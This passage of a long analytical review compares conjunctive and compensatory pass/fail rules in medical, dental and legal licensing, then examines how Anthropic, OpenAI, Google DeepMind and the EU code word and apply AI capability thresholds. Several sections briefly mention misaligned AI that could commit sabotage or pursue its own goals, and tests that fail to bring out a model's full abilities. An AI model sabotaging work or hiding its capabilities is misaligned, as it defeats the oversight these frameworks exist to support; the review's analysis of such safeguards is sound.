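| −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.2% |

Kavelaars and colleagues point out that a trial needs fewer patients under the "any" and compensatory rules when the correlation is negative, and fewer under the "all" rule when it is positive. The "all" rule typically needs the most patients.

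They also adjust the rules before comparing them. With two unrelated outcomes and a 5% limit on each, the "any" rule would declare a useless treatment better 9.75% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5%, it needs a limit of about 2.5% on each outcome. In their simulation, the adjusted rules kept such errors under control.

Most simulations of examinations don't make an adjustment like this. They use the same nominal passing grade for the conjunctive and compensatory rules, which leads to very different pass rates, and then compare the errors. A comparison that held the false-pass rate constant and measured which rule fails fewer competent candidates would be more useful to a board. The board would still need one definition of competence for both rules. Kavelaars and colleagues make the definition part of the choice of rule, since each rule reflects a different view of what makes a treatment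 better.

### Assumptions about scores and candidates

Douglas and Mislevy's method, as applied in these studies, assumes that scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. Real scores often don't, and Möltner and colleagues had to transform their scores before using the method. If only a few percent of candidates fail, the method's accuracy depends almost entirely on how well the distribution describes the weakest candidates.

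Yocarini cut off the bell curve of grades at 1 and 10, which changed the correlations between courses. The correlation intended to be 0.1 was actually 0.19, so the simulation is weaker evidence about nearly unrelated courses than one would expect from its labels. The higher correlations changed less.

The method also needs a reliability estimate for every test, and it treats these estimates as exact. If a board assumes a test's reliability is 0.84 when it is really 0.70, and the cut score is at the mean, the board will expect to misclassify 13% of candidates but will actually misclassify about 18%.

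Yocarini's simulation seems to mishandle reliability at low true grades. To allow for guessing by weak students, Yocarini made the tests less reliable at lower true grades. In the condition with an average reliability of 0.4, the formula gives a negative reliability for true grades below about 4.1, and the code replaces this with 0.01. The measurement error then has a standard deviation of about 12 grade points on a scale from 1 to 10. A student with a true grade of 4 has about a 32% chance of getting a 10 and a 41% chance of getting a 1. This affects a third of the 144 combinations, though only a small share of the grades in them. At a reliability of 0.8, where the problem doesn't arise, the false-pass rate of the 5.5-average rule is 0.49, compared with 0.62 overall.

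All these simulations also assume that candidates behave the same way under every rule. Yocarini acknowledges this and doubts that students can direct their studying precisely enough to strongly influence their true grades. But they may not need much precision to neglect a subject they dislike. In the example with two papers, suppose that 100 of the strong candidates learn that only the average counts and become uneven ones. If the job requires both skills, the compensatory rule's errors rise from 300 to about 395, but a simulation that used the original true scores would still give 300.

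## What examination records and later performance show

Examination records describe real candidates, including those who neglect a subject they dislike, but they don't contain anyone's true scores. Researchers can apply two rules to the same records and count the candidates who pass under one but fail under the other. To find out which of those decisions are wrong, they have to estimate the true scores with a model or follow the candidates into later courses and jobs.

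Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, reviewed 63 studies of practical examinations in dentistry and found only five that directly examined how schools set the standard or structured the pass/fail decision. Setzer, Cheng and Liu (2023), in *Classification Accuracy and Consistency of Compensatory Composite Test Scores*, report that research on how accurate and consistent compensatory decisions are is also scarce. Clauser and Wainer (2016), in *A Tale of Two Tests (and of Two Examinees)*, complain that people who recommend using several measures too rarely explain exactly how to use them.

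### Who fails at Heidelberg

Möltner and colleagues analysed the results of 147 medical students at Heidelberg who took three components in the winter of 2012–13. Two were written papers, one in internal and general medicine and one in clinical chemistry. The third was a practical examination in which students carry out clinical tasks at a series of stations. Each component had a reliability above 0.75. Students had to pass all three, and seven failed at least one.

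Using Douglas and Mislevy's method, Möltner and colleagues estimated that 2.3% of the students, or between three and four people, were truly below the standard on at least one component. The table gives their estimates as numbers of students, for a single attempt at each component and for the three attempts that Heidelberg allows.

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Below the standard, fail | 2.8 | 1.6 |
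| Below the standard, pass (false pass) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Meet the standard, fail (false fail) | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Meet the standard, pass | 138.6 | 143.3 |

With one attempt, 82% of the students below the standard fail, but only 36% of the students who fail are truly below the standard. Nearly everyone in the class is competent, so even with a false-fail rate of just 3.5%, more competent than incompetent students fail.

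With two retakes, the rule stops only 47% of the students below the standard, assuming nobody learns between attempts. Möltner and colleagues conclude that this arrangement identifies incompetent students poorly. But their figures also show that about 83% of the students who fail for good are below the standard, and that retakes reduce the total number of errors from 5.6 to 2.1. Retakes save almost four competent students for every additional incompetent one who passes, so they are worth having unless a false pass is about four times as bad as a false fail, which it might well be in medicine.

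The Heidelberg estimates don't quite fit Zieky and Perie's warning that the least reliable score controls the result when students must pass every part. Cohen's kappa for decision consistency was between 0.33 and 0.41 for the single components but 0.47 for all three together. Kappa tends to be low when very few people fail, and 1% to 3% of students fail each component, compared with about 5% for the combination. The combined decision is still not very consistent, since slightly more than half of the students who fail would pass an equivalent set of tests.

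These estimates depend on a model of three or four students whom nobody can identify. Transforming the scores to fit a bell curve moved the weakest students closer to the cut score, where a lucky pass is more likely, so the real examination may fail more of them than the model suggests. But the tests may be less accurate near the cut score than the model assumes, which would make the real decisions worse.

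Möltner and colleagues did not apply a compensatory rule to these students, so the study can't show whether one would do better. They suggest adding a second test. The first test would have a high cut score, so that hardly any incompetent students pass it. Everyone who fails would then take a second test with questions that separate barely competent students from those just below competence. Most questions on an ordinary examination do this badly because they are designed to distinguish between typical students.

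### How many results change

Onishi (2018) compared the two rules on the records of 251 doctors who took Japan's national certification examination in primary care between 2015 and 2017. The examination applies a conjunctive rule to four components. For the first two, doctors see six actors playing patients. Physician examiners score their clinical work, and the actors score their communication. The other two are a multiple-choice test and a portfolio of reports on 18 areas of practice.

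| Component or rule | Weight in the composite | Reliability of the score | Candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical work | 20% | 0.64 | 7.6% |
| Communication | 15% | 0.54 | 6.4% |
| Multiple choice | 30% | 0.69 | 4.4% |
| Portfolio | 35% | 0.88 | 6.8% |
| Conjunctive rule | – | – | 18.7% |
| Compensatory rule | – | 0.86 | 4.8% |

Under the conjunctive rule 47 doctors fail, compared with 12 under the compensatory rule. If the composite cut score is the weighted average of the four component cut scores, anyone who fails the composite must also have failed a component, so the change of rule affects 35 doctors, or 14% of all candidates. Failures on different components overlap little. If they were independent, about 23% of candidates would fail at least one component, which isn't far above the actual 18.7%.

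The Japanese association doesn't publish its cut scores, so Onishi describes these failure rates as a simulation based on actual results. When Onishi merges clinical work and communication into one score before calculating the composite, 7.6% of candidates fail under the compensatory rule, up from 4.8%. Merging two parts of a weighted total can't change the total by itself, so the weights or the cut score must also have changed.

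The study's main conclusion, that the conjunctive rule may be much less reliable, rests on a comparison of two different measures. The conjunctive rule's 0.33 is a kappa for the consistency of pass/fail decisions, while the compensatory rule's 0.86 is the reliability of the composite score. As Mehrens points out in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests*, licensing tests exist to produce a yes-or-no decision, so the fair comparison is between two kappas. If composite scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.86 and a failure rate of 4.8% imply a kappa of about 0.55. The compensatory rule is still more consistent, but the gap shrinks from 0.53 to about 0.22.

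Onishi also uses an example of five components, each with a reliability of 0.90, and multiplies the reliabilities to get an overall consistency of 0.59. But a reliability isn't a probability, so the product doesn't measure consistency. At Heidelberg, the combined decision was more consistent than the decision on any single component.

Merging only the two scores from the patient encounters, and keeping the other requirements separate, raised the kappa from 0.33 to 0.50 and left the failure rate at 18.7%. This may be the most useful result for a board. The two scores correlate at 0.62, far above the correlations between the other components, so treating them as one skill is reasonable. Some of that correlation is probably shared error, though, because both scores come from the same six encounters. If their errors were independent, tests with reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.54 could hardly correlate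 above 0.59.

Full compensation would be more worrying, because with these weights a doctor who scores 10 points lower on communication loses 1.5 points on the composite and can make that up with about four extra points on the portfolio. Onishi does not go as far as advising against conjunctive rules, because separate requirements may protect patients.

Dutch university records show even larger differences. Yocarini collected the grades of 1,120 law students who had completed their first year under a compensatory rule. About 48% of them had at least one grade below 6. The law programme gives whole-number grades, so these were 5s, which are fails under the usual Dutch pass mark of 5.5. Under an ordinary conjunctive rule, nearly half of the students would have had to retake something before completing the year, though some would presumably have studied differently if they had known that every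 course counted separately.

A comparison can also find no difference because the two rules are nearly the same. Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, tested 13 surgical trainees in Ireland on eight simulated tasks, such as removing an appendix. The same nine trainees passed under a compensatory rule and under what the paper calls a conjunctive rule. But the second rule only added the requirement to pass at least half of the tasks, so a trainee could fail four of them. A conjunctive rule in the usual sense would have required passing all eight, which only one trainee did.

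Thirteen trainees are too few to settle even the narrower comparison. If the two rules gave different results for one trainee in ten, a sample of this size would show no difference about a quarter of the time. The scores were also not very precise. Toale and colleagues estimate that they would need 14 stations to judge reliably whether a trainee meets the standard. All seven senior trainees passed and four of the six junior ones failed, which suggests that the assessment measures something related to experience. This pattern doesn't help us choose between the rules, because both gave the same results.

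### One serious mistake

Some examinations fail a candidate for a single dangerous mistake, whatever their score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* studies this rule in one year of a US dental licensing examination taken by 284 candidates. Candidates carried out procedures on real or simulated patients. They could make a few minor errors and still pass, but one *critical error*, such as drilling so deep that a simple filling was no longer possible, meant failure. Three examiners normally inspected each piece of work, and an error counted only if at least two noted it.

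| Procedure | Number carried out | Failed for a critical error only | Failed for minor errors only | Failed for both | Correlation between the two kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgam filling | 275 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0.55 |
| Composite filling | 276 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Crown | 160 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Total | 711 | 22 | 4 | 5 | 0.38 |

Without the critical-error rule, 9 procedures instead of 31 would have led to a failure. The rule changed only 3% of all results but accounted for 71% of the failures.

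The drawbacks of relying on the total score are clearest for composite fillings (made of tooth-coloured resin). Candidates who made more minor errors were hardly more likely to make critical ones, and none of the 11 who failed would have failed on points. Changing the cut score for the total would have done almost nothing to identify them. This is good evidence that the rule detects something the total misses, but it could be detecting either dangerous dentistry or disagreement between examiners.

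Examiners often disagreed. Including root canal treatment, they noted 280 critical errors, of which at least one colleague confirmed 111, or 40%. For minor errors, the figure was 23%. Most of the unconfirmed errors may never have happened, in which case requiring a second examiner protected many candidates from an unfair failure. Or the errors may have been real and examiners often missed them. Suppose every noted error was real and three examiners each noticed a given error independently with the same probability. A 40% confirmation rate would then imply a probability of about 36%, and the two-out-of-three requirement would catch only about 30% of all critical errors. The records don't show which explanation is right, but a careful second inspection of the disputed teeth could.

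In the root canal examination, every error counted as critical. Candidates failed 35 of the 171 procedures, or 20%, compared with 4% to 6% in the other three examinations. Root canals may be harder, but a board that keeps adding errors to its critical list should expect a higher failure rate.

### After a low grade in statistics

Opponents of compensation worry that people who pass this way will do worse later, especially in courses that build on earlier ones. For example, a student who offsets a low grade in Statistics I still has to take Statistics II.

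Yocarini followed 1,077 psychology students from Statistics I to Statistics II, and 1,120 law students from an introductory course in constitutional and administrative law to a second-year course in constitutional law. Both programmes required a first-year average of 6.0. Students could offset a low grade with higher ones if it was at least 4.0 in psychology or 4.5 in law, and they could retake two of their eight tests.

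About 38% of the psychology students scored below 6.0 in Statistics I. In both programmes, students with lower grades in the first course tended to get lower grades in the second. Yocarini used *latent class regression*, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns in their data, and found three groups of psychology students.

| Group | Share of students | First-year average | Average in Statistics I | Average in Statistics II |
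|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 23% | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 56% | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Strong | 21% | 7.6 | 7.3 | 8.5 |

Students in the weak group had grades below 6.0 in almost three of their eight courses, and their average grade in Statistics II was a fail. Some students in the other two groups also compensated for a low grade in Statistics I, but those groups did well on average. Compensation therefore seems risky mainly for students who are barely passing overall. Yocarini suggests that the others may have learned useful skills in other courses.

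The law results were similar but less pronounced. Dividing the students into two groups fitted the data best, and the weaker group, about two-thirds of the students, averaged 5.8 in the second-year course. When Yocarini divided the law students into three groups, the weakest group, a quarter of the students, averaged 5.2.

These group averages probably exaggerate how well a first-year record predicts a poor second-year grade, because the method also uses the second-year grade to sort the students. A student with an average first-year record and a very low grade in Statistics II is more likely to be put in the weak group, which lowers that group's average. A university deciding which students can continue doesn't have the second-year grade yet. It would be better to form the groups from first-year records alone and then compare their later grades.

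The same problem affects a result about retakes. Within the weak group, students who had retaken two first-year tests averaged 5.3 in Statistics II, while those who had retaken none averaged 4.5. Yocarini thinks the extra studying may have helped, and treats the pattern as exploratory. If retakes do help, that supports making students repeat a failed course. But students with no retakes resemble the middle group, so the method may have put many of them in the weak group *because* they did so badly in Statistics II.

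Arnold's 2011 study of economics students, which Yocarini cites, found the opposite pattern, in which students with more retakes tended to do worse in the later course. That could also be misleading, since weaker students need more retakes.

A more basic limitation is that every student in the study was under a compensatory rule. Some of the weak psychology students might have failed Statistics II even if the university had made them repeat Statistics I until they passed. Comparing them with earlier students wouldn't help much, because Rotterdam introduced compensation at the same time as a limit on retakes and a requirement to earn all first-year credits. A convincing test would randomly assign students who narrowly failed Statistics I to repeat it or to go on.

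The study includes only students who met the first-year requirements, and about 7% of the psychology students and 17% of the law students had no grade in the second-year course. If many of those without a grade had dropped out because they were struggling, the averages in that course would be too high.

### From the examination to the job

For licensing, performance in a second course is a poor substitute for outcomes for patients and clients. Direct evidence is rare because it takes so long to collect. Norman, writing for bar examiners about medicine's experience, remarks that few people are willing to wait a decade or two to see how their graduates turn out.

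Norman asks whether performance tests predict outcomes such as malpractice better than multiple-choice tests do, and describes some of the results as quite counterintuitive. The test that looks most like the job isn't necessarily the best predictor of who will do the job badly. This matters for the choice of rule because boards often want a separate cut score for a practical component on the basis of that resemblance. In dentistry, Espada-Salgado and colleagues found that practical examination scores had a moderate or strong relationship with clinical performance in some studies, and a weak relationship or one limited to particular skills in others.

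Kane objects to judging licensing examinations by how well they predict later success. In his view, the bar examination protects the public from one threat, lawyers who lack basic competence, and nobody should expect it to predict how well a lawyer will perform in practice. Other requirements, such as the character check, deal with other threats.

This is a good answer to the complaint that lawyers with very high scores are no better than lawyers with ordinary ones. It is less convincing as a defence of a particular cut score or rule. A board that rejects someone for failing one component is still predicting, if only at the bottom of the scale, that this person would have served clients worse than the people it accepts.

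Later performance also depends on more than the candidate's skills. The National Research Council's *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) describes licensing tests as one of many influences on teaching quality, along with salaries and working conditions. If teachers who narrowly passed tend to get jobs in schools with fewer resources, their pupils' results will look worse for reasons unrelated to the test.

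### The candidates who never practise

The biggest obstacle to evaluating these rules is that people who fail a licensing examination usually don't get to practise. Researchers therefore can't count the patients a strict rule protects from harm, which is its main benefit. They can study only those who passed, and the rule itself changes how those people's scores relate to their later work.

Suppose a board gives a communication test and a knowledge test that are unrelated to each other. Among all candidates, communication scores have a correlation of 0.2 with later performance and knowledge scores a correlation of 0.5. Under the conjunctive rule, candidates must be at or above the mean on both tests, and under the compensatory rule their average must be at or above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, a researcher who follows only the people who passed will find these correlations:

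| People the researcher can follow | Communication and later performance | Knowledge and later performance |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Those who passed under the conjunctive rule | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Those who passed under the compensatory rule | −0.03 | 0.37 |

Under either rule, both correlations fall because the people with the lowest scores are missing. Under the compensatory rule, the correlation for communication disappears because anyone who passed with poor communication must have had excellent knowledge, which made up for it at work as well as in the examination. The researcher could easily conclude that communication doesn't matter and advise the board to drop the test, although it does predict performance.

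Analysing both scores together solves this problem because the researcher can compare people with the same knowledge score but different communication scores. This works only if an extra point of communication makes the same difference at every level. If slightly poor communication is harmless but very poor communication is dangerous, a conjunctive or mixed rule has already excluded the people who pose the danger.

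Another difficulty is that serious complaints are rare, so detecting a difference takes a large sample. Suppose that 2% of doctors who pass every component receive a serious complaint within a given period, compared with 3% of those who pass only through compensation. Researchers would need about 3,800 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. In the Japanese records, a compensatory rule would have passed about 35 additional doctors in three years, and at that rate it would take more than 300 years to reach 3,800.

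Larger professions offer better opportunities to study later performance. A lawyer with 263 points on the Uniform Bar Examination can practise in a state that requires 260 but not in one that requires 270. To learn whether people whom stricter states reject do worse in practice, researchers could compare the disciplinary records of lawyers who scored 260 to 269 with those of higher-scoring lawyers in the same state. To compare conjunctive and compensatory rules, they would also need each lawyer's scores on the separate parts of the examination.

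A board that switches from a conjunctive rule to a compensatory one could keep recording component scores and follow everyone who would have failed under the old rule. The United States made a bigger change when it cancelled the Step 2 Clinical Skills examination for doctors. Some doctors licensed since then would have failed its communication component, and researchers could compare the complaint records of doctors licensed before and after the change. But many in the later group trained during the pandemic, so it would be hard to tell whether any difference came from the missing examination or from disrupted training.

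## How AI developers word and apply their triggers

Several AI developers have published policies that set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards each threshold calls for. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they follow EU law, has a safety chapter with similar requirements. None of these four documents contains a formula for turning a set of evaluation results into a verdict.

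| Text | Is one domain enough to require safeguards? | How do several evaluations in a domain combine? | What if the results are inconclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Unstated; two executives make the final judgement | No general rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Unstated; a committee advises and management decides | The committee can ask for deeper tests |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | An alert on early tests leads to a fuller assessment | The alert should come before the model reaches the threshold |
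| EU code, July 2025 | Yes, and the overall risk also counts | The developer chooses a method and justifies it | The developer must leave a safety margin |

### Different lists of domains

All four texts treat the domains separately, but their lists of domains differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1): the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
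- Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2): the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon about as destructive as Covid-19, or worse.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: models can do the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up. For now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

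Cyber is missing from this list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports the cyber tests separately from the tests for the policy's thresholds. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic still restricts what the model can do in cyber. Fable blocks some tasks, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. So a developer can apply strong safeguards in a domain without having a threshold for it, and someone who hears that a Claude model has crossed no new threshold learns nothing about its cyber abilities.

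OpenAI sets capability thresholds for cyber, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that improves itself. Each has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

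The EU code lists four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer may go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. This is close to a mixed rule, since a model with several moderate risks could be acceptable on each one but unacceptable overall.

### From preset tests to judgement

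Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came much closer to a numerical rule. It named evaluations in advance and required them to leave a sixfold margin in scale between the current model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024. It argued that preset tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the exact size of the margin.

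In a review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) also lists evaluations that left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as running it several times and keeping the best answer. These omissions lower the observed score, which makes a missed alarm more likely under any rule. Anthropic considered a serious underestimate unlikely.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards only if it could show that a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Inconclusive results fairly clearly failed this standard, because a model that might be close to a threshold has not been shown to be far enough from it.

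The current policy has no such general rule. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must also approve.

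The OpenAI committee in the table is the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the group recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind decides in two stages. It first runs early warning evaluations, with an alert level set below the threshold. A model that reaches the alert level gets a fuller assessment, and people then judge whether it has reached the threshold. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in 2024 for models that can act on their own, turning a threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically apply them.

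The EU code deals with uncertainty most directly. It requires the safety margin to allow for the limits of the evaluations, including the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. Since each developer sets its own margin, two developers with identical results could reach different verdicts.

### "And" and "or" inside a single threshold

Even when a policy has no rule for combining evaluations, the definition of a threshold often contains one. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the most elaborate:

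models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost

**or**

(AI progress is at least twice as fast as expected without AI's help **and** at least twice the fastest lasting pace seen without it **and** automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further)

"Competitive cost" means within a factor of five. The fastest lasting pace has to cover at least three generations of models. Anthropic can also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

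Twice the pace means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so twice the pace is an 81-fold improvement in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling the pace also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling one input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

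The requirement to beat both baselines matters most when progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose a capability index once rose by 10 points a year without AI's help, would now rise by only 6 without it, and actually rises by 14. The threshold is not met, because 14 is more than twice 6 but less than twice 10. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, explaining that if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, it expects the trend to continue rather than accelerate out of control.

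The CB-2 threshold joins its conditions with "and". A model must take a team through the whole process, from designing the biological or chemical agent to testing, formulating and spreading it. A model that fails at any one step stays below the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability uses "or". A model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

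### What the developers decided

| Decision | Evidence towards the threshold | Evidence away from it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | OpenAI thought the ability possible | No definitive evidence of real help to novices | High, as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber, 2025 | Results above the alert level | The fuller assessment | Below the threshold, but faster work on safeguards |
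| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research, February 2026 | Harder to rule out than before | Anthropic's partly subjective assessment | Below the threshold, but with an extra risk report |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber, August to September 2026 | Test results and expert assessments | Evidence still preliminary in August | "Cannot rule out", then Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, novel weapons, November 2026 | Large time savings | Low feasibility scores and poor judgement | Below CB-2 |
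| Anthropic's overall progress, AI research, November 2026 | Pace roughly doubled, with more expected | No current model judged to meet the threshold | Threshold met, on expectations |

### Acting without proof

ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, was the first OpenAI product to get the High safeguards for biology. OpenAI had defined High as the ability to give novices meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had this ability but would apply the safeguards anyway.

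In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results "in addition to expert assessments", it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cyber. Critical safeguards apply during development, so if OpenAI had waited for a firm verdict, it would have kept building a possibly Critical model without them.

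OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" describes a probability without giving a number. Under the expected-loss rule, a developer should act once the chance of danger reaches 5% if it considers a missed alarm 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or 20% if it considers a missed alarm four times as bad. The phrase would fit a chance of 5% or 50% equally well, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the decision was.

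The phrase also makes the verdict very hard to prove wrong. If later tests had shown that Astra was well below Critical, OpenAI's August statement would still have been true. So we can't count such verdicts as false alarms the way we can count mistaken passes and fails in a simulation.

Anthropic had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but reached the opposite conclusion. It determined that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, its policy's threshold for AI research at the time, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company that applied safeguards whenever it couldn't confidently rule out that a model had crossed a threshold might have applied them to Opus 4.6.

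The practical consequences differed less than the verdicts did. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals, and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. One of the consequences therefore depended on whether the new model was clearly more capable than an earlier one, which is an easier question to answer.

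In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber results passed Google's alert level. Google judged that the model had not reached the threshold but that a revised version might within months, and it brought forward its work on safeguards.

### Large gains but no CB-2

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached CB-2. Both findings can be true under the current definition of CB-2, because a team can save months of work by using a model and still need one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could complete the work.

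They would have been harder to reconcile under an older definition. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have met it. Anthropic changed the wording again on 26 May 2026, weeks before the verdict on Mythos 5, and said the new wording better matched the threat that concerned it. That may be right, since almost any capable model gives some help to an expert team. But the timing makes it hard to convince outsiders that Anthropic hadn't seen the model's results before changing the wording.

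Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, though "with some uncertainty". It judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5. The uncertainty was not enough to set off the CB-2 trigger. Wrongly concluding that a model has not reached CB-2 would matter less than the word "threshold" suggests, because Anthropic plans to respond to CB-2 mainly by extending protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to more uses of the model.

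*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise with Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. People worked with the model on two problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. These were presumably harmless stand-ins for work on weapons.

Several results pointed towards CB-2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. If participants used all 16 hours mentioned in the exercise and a working day is eight hours, the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished the bacteriophage problem within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same about the rare-earth problem.

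Other results were evidence against it. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. The members of the team with the highest overall score were bacteriophage experts, so their own expertise may explain some of the quality. Participants' statements about what they could have done alone are also weak evidence, because people often misjudge this.

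If Anthropic had averaged these results, the time savings could have offset the low feasibility scores. But the definition requires the model to supply everything a world-leading specialist would, including a plan that works, so saving time can't make up for an unworkable plan. The participants also reported problems with the software they used to access the model. If better software would have raised the feasibility scores, the exercise underestimated what the model can do.

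The blogger agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody knows which result would have changed it, such as whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough, or 8. If the developer doesn't decide this in advance, each new model can look like a small step from the last, and the developer may never find a natural point to declare the threshold crossed.

### A pace close to double

Anthropic changed its verdict on AI research during 2026, and outsiders had unusually good access to the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the company's statements, including those in the prospectus for its planned share sale.

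| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the wording of the threshold |
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" |
| 1 September | Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 speeds up research in line with current trends |
| 2 November | The prospectus says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR says Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by mid-July |
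| 9 November | Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The prospectus says Anthropic has met it |

The August report's conclusion rested on a very narrow margin. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the acceleration factor was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. This is like scoring 59 when the cut score is 60. If the estimate has a typical error of 0.2 and we have no other information, there is about a 44% chance that the true factor is at least 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but disagrees about how clearly they were below the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had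 not crossed it by then.

The factor also depends on the baseline, which in the policy is progress without significant help from AI. METR instead compared Anthropic's pace with an earlier period and found that it had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers estimated that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to the use of AI in research, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports.

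Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made it only 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double what it would have been without AI. The policy can be read this way, or "expected" can simply mean the earlier trend, in which case a factor of 1.97 is almost enough. The blogger quoted above gives METR's estimate of AI's effect as about 1.9, and possibly as high as 3, so whether the threshold is met could depend on which reading is used.

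The threshold is also harder to meet when Anthropic gives AI less credit for earlier acceleration. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came mostly from causes other than AI. If that is right, and if the speed-up lasted for three generations of models, later progress has to double the faster pace of 2025.

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, since either an observed or an expected doubling counts. There is good reason to count expected doublings, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has accelerated, the research behind that acceleration has already happened.

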